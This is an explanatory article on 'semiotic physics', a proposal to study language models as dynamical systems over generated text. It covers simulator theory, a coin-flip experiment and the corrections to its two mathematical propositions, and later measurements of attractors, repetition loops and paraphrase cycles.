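# Semiotic physics: studying language models as dynamical systems over text

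## Simulator theory and the proposal for a physics of text

Semiotic physics is a proposal for studying large language models through the text they generate. "Semiotic" means relating to signs. Its proponents treat the model as a law of motion and a piece of generated text as a path governed by that law. They hope to find regularities in these paths, roughly as astronomers did in the paths of planets. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who signs as Jan K, published the main statement, "Semiotic physics", on 3 January 2023 and revised it on 21 February. Between those dates, metasemi added a companion piece, "A note on 'semiotic physics'". Both posts appeared on LessWrong, a web forum with many readers in AI safety, and both build on "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous janus.

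### Tokens and the loop

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, one run of the trained network computes only the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate a paragraph, a program runs the network in an autoregressive loop. After each run, the program picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Only the text carries over from one round to the next, so metasemi compares it with the tape of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that keeps its working memory on a strip of paper.

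The program usually draws the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "The lawyer picked up the" a model gives "phone" a probability of 60 percent and "file" 10 percent (the figures are invented). In about one run out of ten the program draws "file", and the model then continues a different story, so every token is a branch point. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which means that ten draws have about 10^47 possible outcomes, nearly all of them gibberish with a minute probability. A program can also take the most likely token every time, in which case it follows only one branch.

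### The rule and the characters

janus wrote "Simulators" before ChatGPT came out, when writers on AI safety still thought in terms of a few hypothetical kinds of AI: agents that pursue a goal, oracles that give true answers, genies that carry out commands, and tools for a single task. janus argued that GPT, by which janus means any transformer trained to predict the next token, fits none of these. Depending on the prompt, it can produce the words of a smuggler planning a route or those of the customs officer. It will continue a question with a wrong answer if that is most likely to follow in that kind of text, and sometimes it continues with another question.

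janus's own category is the simulator, meaning the trained model seen as a rule that carries any text forward. A character, object or process that appears in the text is a simulacrum. The comparison that makes this clearest is with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns in it, the gliders, crawl across the grid. The rule itself doesn't crawl anywhere, and one can study it without ever asking where it is going. Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, give a pair of textual examples. A prompt for a description of a forest yields a stream and some sunlight, which want nothing. A prompt for a speech on recycling yields a speaker who is out to persuade an audience, and if there is any agency here it belongs to the speaker.

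It is less settled how closely a simulacrum coincides with a stretch of text. In the main post, Jan K ties each simulacrum to a particular trajectory, the sequence of tokens so far, including the prompt. A commenter objected that the same character can appear in many texts, and that only many texts together give an adequate picture of it. janus agreed and replied with a short piece titled "Simulacra are Things". On this account, a simulated person ends when the scene changes and the person is no longer in it, even if the text continues. janus also writes that simulacra relate to the simulator as things relate to physics, and that things can overlap and contain one another.

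janus's practical advice is to stop attributing a character's properties to the model, just as nobody attributes a student's failure in an exam to the laws of physics. Researchers would give GPT-3 one clumsy prompt, get a wrong answer and report that GPT-3 could not do the task, and then somebody else would find a prompt with which it could. But while a character's ignorance is weak evidence about the model, its knowledge is rather strong evidence. If a character in a generated story knows a fact that is not in the prompt, then, barring a lucky guess, the fact came from the trained network. A student's knowledge, by contrast, is in the student's brain and not in the laws of physics. janus saw that the comparison with physics fails at this point and put off the details.

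The seminar was about models trained only to predict text. To make a current chatbot, developers train such a model further until it nearly always responds as one helpful assistant. Bereska and Gavves see this further training as building an agent on top of the simulator, and they do not count GPT-4 as a GPT in their sense.

### Three questions about one story

That seminar ran for several months and produced a series of posts, the *Simulator seminar sequence*. In it, the participants say the seminar was meant to find central structures and open problems in a theory that was still under development. The first post lists ten names, including Jan, janus and metasemi, and "Semiotic physics" is the second post. A language model summarised the transcript of a session, and a language model then drafted parts of "Semiotic physics" from the summaries. The participants checked the result for conceptual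 accuracy but left many oddities of wording in place. (janus had likewise spliced passages by GPT-3 into "Simulators".) The post was revised on 21 February because commenters had pointed out that both of its mathematical propositions were wrong as stated. Jan K took full responsibility for the errors.

The post opens with a generated greentext about Blake Lemoine. Greentexts are terse first-person stories from internet message boards that typically start with "be me". Curtis and Savulescu recount the real events in *Is Google’s LaMDA conscious?*. Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and published his conversations with it. Google denied the claim and put him on leave. According to Lemoine, as reported by Fortune (2022), LaMDA also had an attorney, a small-time civil rights lawyer who backed off when big firms began to threaten him. The narrator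 of the generated story is an attorney too. A frantic Google employee calls in the middle of the night to say that LaMDA has become sentient, wants legal representation and may be shut down if the company finds out. The employee asks the attorney to come over and talk to it.

Jan K says of this story that nobody can explain why the model produced exactly this text, which properties of a text predict how it will continue, or how to change those properties to get the continuation we want.

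One answer to the first question is that the program drew each token at random from the probabilities the network had computed, and that the network computed those probabilities because of the text it was trained on. Jan K grants that both statements are true but says that they have only "descriptive adequacy". They resemble the forecast that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, will win its next game, which one can make confidently and correctly without being able to explain any of its moves. The statements lack "explanatory adequacy" because they fit every text the model could produce, including one in which the attorney hung up and went back to sleep, so they don't explain why it produced this one.

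Jan K also gives a reason to expect only a partial answer. Each random draw adds information that was in neither the prompt nor the model. The details of the greentext accumulate this way. They are only possibilities until a draw makes them facts of the story. A draw may even settle a character's intentions or past, which a real person would have had all along. Some events in a generated story therefore happen for no reason, and there may be no better explanation of why the model wrote them than that they were possible. This narrows the first question considerably. If the same prompt is run a thousand times, whatever appears in most of the stories needs an explanation, but a detail that appears once may not have one.

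Semiotic physics is meant to supply the remaining explanations. Jan K defines it as the study of the basic forces and laws that govern signs and symbols. Its concepts come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to a fixed rule.

### What the analogy with physics asserts

In metasemi's reading, tokens correspond to elementary particles. They make up stories and the simulacra in them, as particles make up stars and snails. The random draw corresponds to wave function collapse in quantum mechanics, where one of several possible outcomes becomes the actual one. A finished text corresponds to one branch of the many-worlds interpretation, in which all the outcomes occur, each in its own world. metasemi takes these correspondences from janus.

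metasemi's research method follows from this picture. People worked out the laws of physics by watching what happened under various conditions and guessing at a rule that would produce it. metasemi wants to do the same with generated text by collecting trajectories, studying them patiently, and inferring the forces and laws behind them. This would go on alongside the study of how the network is built and what was in its training data.

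Anyone with a copy of a language model already has its law, because the trained network gives the exact probabilities of the next token for any text. Physicists in Newton's day had no such access to the laws of nature. But researchers still lack a description of the model's law that is short enough to understand, and metasemi explains why they may never get one as short as those in physics. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum system changes over time, fits on one line even though the system's state is vast. A language model has a small state and a vast law.

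The figures for GPT-2 support this. It reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so its vocabulary allows about 10^4814 different full-length texts. Jan K compares a number of this kind with the number of possible states of a universe specified by the position and velocity of every atom. Each atom then has six coordinates, three for position and three for velocity. Even if each coordinate could take only two values, a universe with the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms would have 2^(6 × 10^80) states, far more than 10^4814. One full-length text for GPT-2 takes up about two kilobytes, while the law that acts on it consists of about 1.5 billion numbers in the largest version of the model.

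Jan K's explanation for the imbalance is that physics operates on the world itself, whereas a prompt consists of signs that refer to things outside it. The words "Donald Trump" are very short, but a description of the man detailed enough to predict what he says next would be very long, so the model must hold in its weights what the prompt leaves out. An equation of physics does not need to store facts about particular people. The "laws" of semiotic physics, if there are any, will therefore probably look less like the Schrödinger equation and more like rules of thumb about what tends to happen in texts of a certain kind.

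None of this implies that the model simulates the real world. A language model will continue a story in which Harry Potter casts a spell as readily as a report in which an engineer designs a suspension bridge, because people write both. Bereska and Gavves, however, propose a simulator hypothesis, which holds that a model trained hard enough on text prediction will simulate the causal processes that gave rise to the text. Jan K doubts the extreme version, in which the model would simulate these processes down to the level of quantum mechanics. The Schrödinger equation takes a quantum state as its input, but a prompt is only a few lines of writing. The model would have to consider every quantum state of the world that could have led to those lines, compute the future of each, and average over the results. Jan K expected models to keep using shortcuts that take less computation for at least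 the next two to ten years.

metasemi thinks that semiotic physics would remain a separate subject even if the extreme version came true, and offers a thought experiment. Imagine a simulator that predicts text perfectly because it models the physical world, human brains included. You receive an enormous body of writing and learn that it comes either from this simulator or from a human being, but not which. How do you explain what it says? At bottom the Schrödinger equation is responsible in both cases, and in both cases it is useless to you. For a human author you would turn to what philosophers and linguists have worked out about meaning. The simulator, by assumption, reproduces human thinking in detail, so the same theories apply to its text, and there is no need to find out the source before using them. In that limit, metasemi concludes, semiotic physics converges with human semantics,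 the theory of what expressions mean, and does not turn into ordinary physics.

The argument depends mostly on this assumption. If a model predicts text by shortcuts that have little in common with human thought, the experiment gives no reason to expect that theories of human meaning will fit it. metasemi accepts that some readers will reject the assumption and invites them to treat it as a hypothesis for semiotic physics to test. In its support, metasemi points to how easily GPT-3 produces text that people find rich in meaning, but a good set of shortcuts would also produce such text.

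### The dispute over the name

A linguist may question the need for a new name if the laws of generated text turn out to be those of human semantics. In the comments on metasemi's note, ejb, a doctoral student in computational cognitive science, asked why this work shouldn't be called computational linguistics.

ejb took the two words separately. "Semiotic" might be apt because models also handle program code, mathematics and emojis, which are signs without being natural language. But semiotics has distinctions of its own, such as the one between symbols, which have their meaning by convention, icons, which resemble what they stand for, and indexes, which point to it as smoke points to fire. ejb found no use of these in the seminar's analyses, and added that a text model turns every sign into tokens, hence into symbols, anyway. As for "physics", computational linguists already build dynamic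 models of language, and ejb named Partha Niyogi's work on how languages evolve as an example with a strong flavour of physics. They get by with the word "computational", which more readers understand.

metasemi replied that the name alludes to a lower level of analysis than linguistics, closer to the study of firing neurons. Anticipating the retort that this might explain "physics" but hardly "semiotic", metasemi answered that the particles in this physics are particles of language, and acknowledged only that the usual word for embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model, is "semantic" and not "semiotic". ejb was not persuaded, since most work on language models, in ejb's view, leaves such low-level detail aside and describes structure in high-level behaviour, as linguistics does. On this point ejb has the better of it. metasemi's own method is to watch the output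 and infer laws from it, and a neuroscientist who worked like that would never look at a neuron. The word "physics" has a better defence in the borrowed mathematics, though another commenter, who wanted to keep the mathematics, would have preferred to speak of the complex dynamics of transformers. ejb did soften a little towards "semiotic", because models that take in pictures as well as text begin to blur the line between symbol and icon.

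At least one later project, the research agenda *Towards Computational Semiotics*, has a title close to what ejb was asking for. It keeps "semiotics" and drops "physics", though its web address still contains "semiotic physics". Its central idea also comes from physics. Gauss's theorem lets one study the flow of a field through any closed surface, and the agenda proposes that one could similarly study the flow of signs through any machine that produces them, whether that is a person, a language model or the two working together.

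## The coin-flip experiment and the two propositions

The mathematics of semiotic physics starts from a toy example. Jan K had ada, a small GPT-3 model from OpenAI, write coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A language model can switch from coin flips to prose at any point, so Jan K set the probability of every token other than 1 and 0 to zero. The network then determines the odds of heads and tails at each toss.

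The coin was biased, and its sequences ended in 0 much more often than in 1. The flips also weren't independent, since the probability of heads depended on the earlier flips.

The most important result for the theory concerns the most likely sequence of a given length. With a fair coin, every sequence of n flips has the same probability, 1/2^n. With ada, the most likely sequence ending in 0 is all 0s, and its probability falls far more slowly than 1/2^n as the sequence gets longer. After four or five identical flips, the model gives the same token a probability close to 1, so each further repeat barely lowers the sequence's probability.

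Suppose the model gives 0 a probability of 0.6 on each of the first four flips and 0.98 on each of the next six (the figures are invented). The probability of ten zeros in a row is then 0.6^4 × 0.98^6, or about 0.11, compared with 1/1024, or about 0.001, for a fair coin. If the model stays at 0.98 for ten more flips, the probability of twenty zeros in a row is about 0.09, compared with about one in a million for a fair coin.

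### Coin flips by newer models

Jan K expected the same principle to hold for models other than ada. Later studies support this for the bias, and they show that the pattern a model locks into can change.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked OpenAI's models for flips of a coin with a stated probability of tails, and collected 200 sequences of 50 flips for each model and setting. Two older models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were heavily biased whatever probability the prompt stated. With GPT-4 and with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, the share of tails did follow the prompt. But the text-davinci-003 sequences resembled what people write when they try to be random, with too few long runs and too little variation in the share of tails from one sequence to the next. A simple formula reproduces part of this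 pattern. It sets the probability of tails to 2p minus the share of tails among the last five flips, where p is the probability in the prompt. If p is one half and the last five flips were all tails, the formula makes a sixth impossible, whereas with ada, five in a row made a sixth nearly certain.

Even so, the newer models also fell into loops. When the prompt specified exactly 50 percent tails, most of the output repeated "Heads, Tails", which is as predictable as a row of zeros. When it specified more than 50 percent, most of the sequences from ChatGPT ended up repeating "Tails". When Bigelow and colleagues supplied a repeating pattern such as 011011011, GPT-3.5 models switched rather sharply, after enough repeats, from random-looking flips to continuing the pattern.

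Models of 2026 still show this bias. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) had 25 open-weight models write random sequences of two tokens, sometimes 0 and 1 and sometimes an arbitrary pair such as "car" and "sun". For most pairs, in fewer than a quarter of the steps were the two tokens' probabilities within a factor of two of each other, which is close enough for the random draw to really decide between them. The pair 0 and 1 did better, averaging 0.74 on a standard battery of randomness tests against 0.46 for the other pairs, perhaps because strings of zeros and ones are common in training data. The remaining biases are distinctive enough that a classifier given 32 answers picked out the right one of 237 model configurations 77 percent of the time.

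Single tosses are skewed too. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models call a fair coin 50 times per language, without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "Tails" in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly "Heads" in French. GPT 5.1 was nearly even in Chinese (54 to 46) but strongly skewed in French and Spanish. Every toss began from a fresh prompt, so the experiment tests for the bias but not for locking-in.

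### The definitions

Jan K writes any such sequence as a trajectory (s1, …, sM) of tokens from T, the set of all tokens. The transition rule θ takes a trajectory and returns a probability for every token in T, which for a language model means one run of the network. The sampling procedure φ picks a token to which θ gives nonzero probability. The evolution operator ψ appends that token, turning a text of M tokens into one of M + 1. Applying ψ repeatedly is the autoregressive loop.

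The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given everything before it:

P(s1, …, sB) = P(s1) × P(s2 | s1) × … × P(sB | s1, …, sB−1)

A token bridge is a trajectory of given length that starts on one chosen token and ends on another. "Cat and a dog" and "cat versus a dog" are both bridges from "cat" to "dog". The post sometimes counts a bridge's length in steps and sometimes in tokens, which makes no difference for long bridges. The average action J of a bridge is its mean negative log-probability per token, J = −(1/B) ln P, so a likely bridge has low action. Every sequence of fair flips has an average action of ln 2, about 0.69, while the ten zeros in the invented example come to about 0.22. The term "action" comes from mechanics, where one can often find a body's path between two points by looking for the path of least action. Jan K hopes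 to study text in the same way, by looking for the bridge with the lowest action.

### Is the state a token or the whole context?

In dynamical systems theory, the state is what one must know about the present to work out what can happen next and how likely it is. Jan K takes the state to be a single token, so a text is a path from token to token, and adds in a footnote that the transition rule is "by definition Markovian". A process is Markovian if the probabilities of the next step depend only on the present state. The coin flips are not Markovian if the states are single tokens, because the sequences 1 1 1 1 0 and 0 0 0 0 0 end on the same token, but another 0 is almost certain only after the second.

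One commenter therefore called the terminology misleading and proposed treating the whole sequence as the state. A trajectory would then be a list of sequences, each one token longer than the last. The commenter added that if the token is treated as the state, the process is no longer Markovian and the mathematics becomes very hard. Another commenter thought a token was too small to be the state, just as a single pixel is too small to be the state of a film, and doubted that even the full text shows the whole state. This commenter granted that the latest token is enough for ordinary coin tosses, but not for writing out the digits of pi, where one also needs to know how many digits have been written.

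According to Jan K, Michael Oesterle and metasemi had argued for the whole sequence before the post came out. Jan K kept the token because it made the mathematics cleaner and fitted a geometric intuition. In a first-order system, the future depends only on the present position x, and x is the state. In a higher-order system, Jan K argued, the state is still x, but the dynamics also depend on the direction from which the system arrived. Jan K offered to concede if someone could refute this argument.

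This doesn't hold under standard usage in physics. A thrown ball's position alone doesn't determine where it goes next, so physicists include its velocity in its state. Jan K follows the same usage when comparing GPT-2 with the universe, including each atom's velocity in the universe's state and treating full-length texts, not single tokens, as GPT-2's states.

Later writers chose the context as the state. In March 2023, a month after the revision, Cleo Nardo (2023) described GPT in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* as a Markov chain with finitely many states, which are strings of tokens. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked this out in detail in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Each new token lengthens the string until the context window is full, and after that each new token replaces the oldest one. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on zeros and ones with a window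 of three tokens. It has 14 states (two strings of length one, four of length two and eight of length three), so all its transition probabilities fit in a table of 14 rows.

They also proved that such a chain has a unique stationary distribution. If the model runs long enough, each string, and hence each token, appears with a fixed frequency that doesn't depend on the prompt. This theorem requires the finite window. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, also takes the whole context as the state but lets it grow without limit, so the chain never returns to an earlier state and the usual theorems about long-run frequencies don't apply directly.

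### Proposition 1: long sequences become improbable

In its January form, Proposition 1 was that the probability of a bridge between two fixed tokens decreases steadily and approaches zero as the bridge gets longer.

A commenter whom Jan K addresses as Erik refuted the claim that probability steadily decreases as sequences get longer. He compared 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 10 with 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10. The longer sequence is probably more likely, because 10 is a strange continuation after 7. Jan K agreed and removed the fixed end from the proposition, which now compares a sequence only with its own extensions. Appending a token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so the probability can't rise.

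The claim that the limit is zero needed a different correction. Several commenters pointed out that a product of infinitely many factors below 1 can stay positive. Suppose the text leaves a loop with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the next, then 1/16, and so on. The probability of never leaving is the product of 1 − 1/n² from n = 2 onwards. Since 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², most terms cancel, and the product up to N is (N + 1)/(2N). This approaches 1/2, so half of all such texts stay in the loop forever. If the chance of leaving is 1/n instead, the product up to N is 1/N, which goes to zero. One commenter gave an example closer to the boundary between zero and positive limits, in which the probability of another zero after n zeros is 1 − 1/n^1.001. The limit is still positive in that case.

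Whether an endless loop can keep a positive probability depends on whether the chances of leaving it at each step add up to infinity. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves the corresponding lemma for texts that may stop at any step. If the chances of stopping at each step, given that the text hasn't stopped yet, add up to infinity, then the probability that the text never stops is zero. When that probability is positive, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, say that probability "leaks" onto infinite sequences, and they prove that many popular families of models don't leak. In a model without leaks, every endless loop has probability zero, so the limit in Proposition 1 is zero without further conditions. This doesn't apply to the coin, because neither of its two tokens ends the text.

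Jan K's repair requires a fixed number ε above zero such that no token ever has a probability greater than 1 − ε. A sequence of B tokens then has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^B, which goes to zero as B grows. If ε is 0.02, no sequence of a thousand tokens can have a probability above two in a billion. The proof allows a finite number of exceptions.

This condition excludes loops whose repeat probability approaches 1, which is what the coin seemed to show. Jan K admits that a real model may violate it by falling into a very strong loop, but notes that even weak models leave some probability of breaking out. A commenter gave a better reason to expect the condition to hold. Softmax, the last operation in these networks, gives every token a probability above zero. A model with a finite window can see only finitely many contexts, so the token probabilities it produces have a maximum, and that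 maximum is below 1. The argument works as long as the program doesn't round that probability up to 1 or discard the unlikely tokens. The argument also agrees with what Farid measured in GPT-2 and Pythia, where a repetition loop became harder to leave as it went on, but only up to a point.

So the revised Proposition 1 is true of ordinary models, but it is a rather weak result. It means only that any particular long text is improbable, whether it is a good novel or gibberish.

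### Proposition 2: does the likeliest bridge set the rate?

There are usually many bridges between two tokens, and the total probability of going from one to the other in B steps is the sum of the probabilities of all bridges of that length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 50,257 possible bridges from "cat" to "dog" with one token in between, and about 2.5 billion with two. Proposition 2 is meant to avoid this sum. According to the proposition, for long bridges, the most likely one alone determines how fast the total shrinks as B grows.

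In January the post gave no proof of this, only the line "Left to the reader as an exercise". One commenter couldn't tell what the proposition meant. The length B went to infinity on the left side of the formula but still appeared on the right, and the symbol between the two sides had no clear meaning. Only the left side was conditioned on the first token, which matters if that token is rare. The commenter's best guess was that the total should be not much higher than the probability of the most likely bridge, but this seemed false to them when the start and end are both "the", a thousand tokens apart. Jan K apologised for the line about the exercise, put the limit on both sides, corrected the symbol, and agreed that talking about bridges was perhaps confusing.

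Erik raised a deeper objection. If a text begins with "This", that tells us almost nothing about the thousandth token, so the probability of any token there should be its general frequency in text. Jan K replied that janus had had the same intuition, and tried to reconcile it with the proposition by arguing that at such distances all bridges from the first token are about equally difficult. Only the frequency of the end token would then matter, and the probability of the most likely bridge should be proportional to it once "appropriately normalized". Erik asked why the normalisation should be linear in B, when some systems need an exponential one. By then Jan K suspected a missing logarithm or minus sign.

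The revised version reads

lim (1/B) ln P(total) = −lim min J

where the limits are for B going to infinity and the minimum runs over all bridges of length B. Jan K calls this a large deviation principle, after the branch of probability theory that studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. For long bridges it would mean that the total is roughly exp(−B × min J).

In the proof, each bridge's probability is written as exp(−BJ). Factoring the largest term, exp(−BJ*), out of the sum leaves 1 plus the sum of exp(−B(J − J*)) over all the other bridges. According to the proof, these terms converge rapidly to zero because J is greater than J* for each of them, so only the likeliest bridge remains.

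A fair coin is enough to show the mistake, though this check isn't in the post. There are 2^(B−1) sequences of B flips that end in 0, each with probability 1/2^B, so their total probability is 1/2 at every length. The left side of the formula is therefore (1/B) ln(1/2), which goes to 0 as B grows. But every sequence has an average action of ln 2, so the right side is −ln 2, or about −0.69. For ten flips, the formula gives a total of 1/1024 instead of 1/2, because it counts only one of the 512 sequences. Jan K also encourages readers to try events such as "at least two times heads" and "tails in the third position". With a fair coin, the probability of the first approaches 1 as the sequence grows and the probability of the second stays at 1/2, but the formula gives 1/2^B for both.

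The proof overlooks the number of bridges. Each term it drops may be exponentially small, but there are exponentially many of them. With the fair coin, the dropped terms don't even shrink relative to the largest one, since all sequences are equally likely. Suppose the number of bridges with average action near J grows like exp(B × h(J)), where h is an entropy. Together they contribute exp(B × (h(J) − J)), and the total grows or shrinks at a rate given by the largest value of h(J) − J. For the fair coin, h and J are both ln 2 and cancel, which gives the correct rate of 0. Setting h to zero gives Proposition 2, but this is legitimate only where few bridges matter.

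The condition that rescued Proposition 1 makes the problem with Proposition 2 worse. If no token ever has a probability above 1 − ε, every bridge has an average action of at least −ln(1 − ε), which is greater than zero. The right side of Proposition 2 is therefore negative and stays away from zero. But if the total probability of reaching an end token doesn't fall towards zero as B grows, the left side goes to 0, and the two sides disagree. In a model with softmax and a finite window, this happens for every end token, because each token has some minimum probability at every step. By the theorem of Zekri and colleagues, the probability of a given token at step B settles at that token's long-run frequency, whatever the first token was, much as Erik had expected.

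A model can take a long time to settle. The tiny model of Zekri and colleagues needed about 300 steps at the usual sampling temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the draws are). At a temperature of 0.2, it hadn't settled after a million steps. At low temperatures, a limit for infinitely long texts may therefore be of little use for describing any text that people actually generate.

Jan K nevertheless plotted both sides of Proposition 2 for ada's coin and found that they agreed. Once the model is locked in its loop of zeros, each further zero adds almost nothing to the action, so the most likely sequence has an average action near zero. With the invented repeat probability of 0.98, it approaches 0.02. The chance that a sequence ends in 0 hardly changes with length, so its rate is also near zero, and a gap of 0.02 is easy to miss on a plot. Sequences that end in 1 don't reveal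 the error either, because a long row of zeros followed by a single 1 also has a low average action. A coin without memory that lands on 0 with probability 0.6 would have exposed the error. Its chance of ending in 0 is 0.6 at every length, so the rate is 0, but its most likely sequence has an average action of 0.51 because each flip multiplies the sequence's probability by 0.6.

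## Loops, attractors and chaos: the definitions and later measurements

Token bridges are strings of tokens, but Jan K cares mostly about what a text means. Texts with no words in common can mean nearly the same thing, as "The meeting is off" and "They cancelled our appointment" do, and changing one word can reverse the meaning, as when "off" becomes "on" in the first sentence. The post therefore adds a function that maps a text to a point in a space of meanings, and a distance between two such points.

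Philosophers of language have argued about that space for more than a century. Jan K recalls the early view that a sentence picks out a piece of the world, and the difficulty of applying it to sentences such as "Run!". The post takes a practical approach and uses the Python package sentence_transformers. Its networks turn a whole text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine distance, which is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles, and at most 2. Jan K admits that the approach may be circular, because it relies on one trained network to determine what another network's text means.

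### Four definitions

Suppose a model continues two slightly different texts. The Lyapunov exponent λ describes how quickly the continuations move apart:

distance after n tokens ≈ initial distance × e^(λn)

If λ is 0.1, a distance of 0.01 grows to 1 in about 46 tokens, because e^4.6 is about 100, and if λ is −0.1, it shrinks to 0.0001 in the same span. Jan K describes the exponent as the speed at which a model loses track of its original input. By this measure, a newsreader's "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock" has a lower exponent than a story built on a random-looking string of characters. The opening of a Shakespeare poem has an even lower exponent, presumably because the model has memorized the poem and a small error in the prompt won't change the continuation.

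An attractor sequence is a text that continuations approach and near which λ is negative, so small changes to the prompt make little difference. One of Jan K's examples is "I am a language model trained by OpenAI", which ChatGPT repeatedly told users who tried to get around its rules. A chaotic sequence has the same definition except that λ is positive. Jan K's examples include prophecies, and stories that a model writes at temperature 0 from a random seed in the prompt. Changing the seed produces a different story, even though the program makes no random choices.

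An absorbing sequence is text that the model seldom leaves after entering it, such as the coin's endless zeros or a prompt that repeats one token many times. Jan K includes loops of meaning as well as literal repetition. A text can be an attractor without being absorbing. For example, many conversations may lead to ChatGPT's stock sentence, but the user's next message can immediately take the conversation elsewhere.

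A commenter objected to the definition of a chaotic sequence. Looking at the end of the text makes sense for an attractor, because different beginnings arrive there. But whatever makes a text chaotic should lie near its start, before the paths separate, and each ending is one of many. The commenter would call a sequence chaotic simply if its exponent is high. This seems right, and it fits Jan K's own examples better, since a seed or a prophecy comes at the beginning of a story.

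Jan K also hoped that the definitions would give access to theorems from dynamical systems theory, among them the Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser theorem. That theorem is an odd choice for a theory of attractors, because it applies to systems without friction, such as planetary orbits, whose motion preserves volume in the space of states. These systems have no attractors, since an attractor squeezes a region of starting points into a smaller one.

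### Why the exponent is hard to measure in text

With random sampling, running the same prompt twice gives two different stories. By the formula, they should never separate, because their initial distance is zero and zero times e^(λn) is still zero. Jan K suggests estimating exponents from many runs with different seeds. Such an estimate mixes the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of random sampling, unless one also measures how far apart runs of an unchanged prompt drift. The alternative is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

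The definition of the Lyapunov exponent requires initial differences that can be made arbitrarily small. But the smallest possible edit to a text is one token, and that can already move the embedding a long way.

The distance is also bounded. Once one story is about a lawsuit and the other about a shipwreck, they can hardly get further apart, so an exponent averaged over a very long run tends to zero however fast they separated. One therefore has to fit λ to the short stretch before the distance levels off. If a one-word edit creates an initial distance of 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the distance reaches 1 after 23 tokens, or about one sentence.

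Later researchers got round these obstacles by measuring something simpler than meaning or by changing how the model generates text.

### How a model leaves a repetition loop

Literal loops are the easiest to detect because they are visible in the tokens, so no embedding is needed. Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size, continue 40 prompts greedily for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, which typically repeated about every 20 tokens.

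As long as a model stays in its loop, its text is fixed, so the logits from the greedy run (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities) also give the exact probability of leaving the loop at any other temperature. At a low temperature T, the chance of leaving during one cycle is about e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the cycle's smallest gap between the logit of the loop's next token and that of its closest rival. This has the same form as the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which describes how heat carries molecules over an energy barrier. In the sixth cycle of GPT-2's loops, the median gap was 2.33. If the closest rival were the only alternative, the chance of leaving would be about 1 percent per cycle at temperature 0.5 and about 9 percent at temperature 1.

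Farid points out that the law follows almost directly from softmax, so its good fit to the data is unsurprising. The main finding is how the gap changes as a loop repeats. In GPT-2, the median gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. A curve that levels off fitted most loops better than one that keeps rising (21 of 36 in GPT-2, 26 of 37 in Pythia).

The gap's growth affects whether a loop can last forever, the question behind Proposition 1. If the gap grew like γ ln c, where c is the number of the cycle, the chance of leaving would fall like c^(−γ/T), and at temperatures below γ some loops would never end. Once the gap levels off, every loop eventually ends, though it may take many cycles. A GPT-2 loop has an even chance of ending within one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and within 1,024 cycles at 0.40. Loops are harder to leave in larger models. The level at which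 the gap settles rose from 3.0 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 4.8 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia.

Raising the temperature gets a model out of a loop, but raising it too far produces nonsense. When Farid let GPT-2 write 200 tokens with ordinary sampling, 68 percent of the texts ended in a loop at temperature 0.3 and none did at 0.9 or above. The share of coherent texts peaked at 82 percent at temperature 0.8 and was below 25 percent at both 0.6 and 0.9. Coherent here means only that a text is neither too repetitive nor too surprising by the standards of human writing.

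Farid then tried to do better than a fixed temperature with three controllers:

| Controller | Effect on GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Raise the temperature when a loop starts | Looping texts at temperature 0.3 fell from 68 to 6 percent, but 94 percent of texts were still repetitive |
| Go back to the start of the loop and draw again | No exact loops at temperature 0.5, but 91 percent of texts were still repetitive |
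| Adjust the temperature continuously by feedback | Between 21 and 83 percent of texts were coherent, no real gain on 82 percent |

Farid's explanation is that the controllers change the noise, but the trap is in the context. The repeated sentences remain in the model's input. This further supports treating the whole context as the state, as some commenters wanted to do.

A small experiment with a reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced something closer to Jan K's loops of meaning. On 18 school mathematics problems at temperature 0.2, none of the model's texts repeated exactly. But in 13 of them, it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it reached its 1,024-token limit. A program that looks for repeated tokens misses this, though measuring the distance between embeddings might catch it.

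### Paraphrases that alternate

Loops also appear when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model paraphrased each of a thousand English sentences, then kept paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds in total. The wording mostly went back and forth instead of drifting further from the original. In one example, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate alternated between "serves as a safeguard" and "acts as a protection", with small variations elsewhere.

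Wang and colleagues measured this on the text itself, using edit distance, the share of characters one must change to turn one version into another. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama-3-70B scored lowest, at 0.60. A direct paraphrase has an edit distance of about 0.68 from its source, so if versions two rounds apart differed by that much, the score would be around 0.32.

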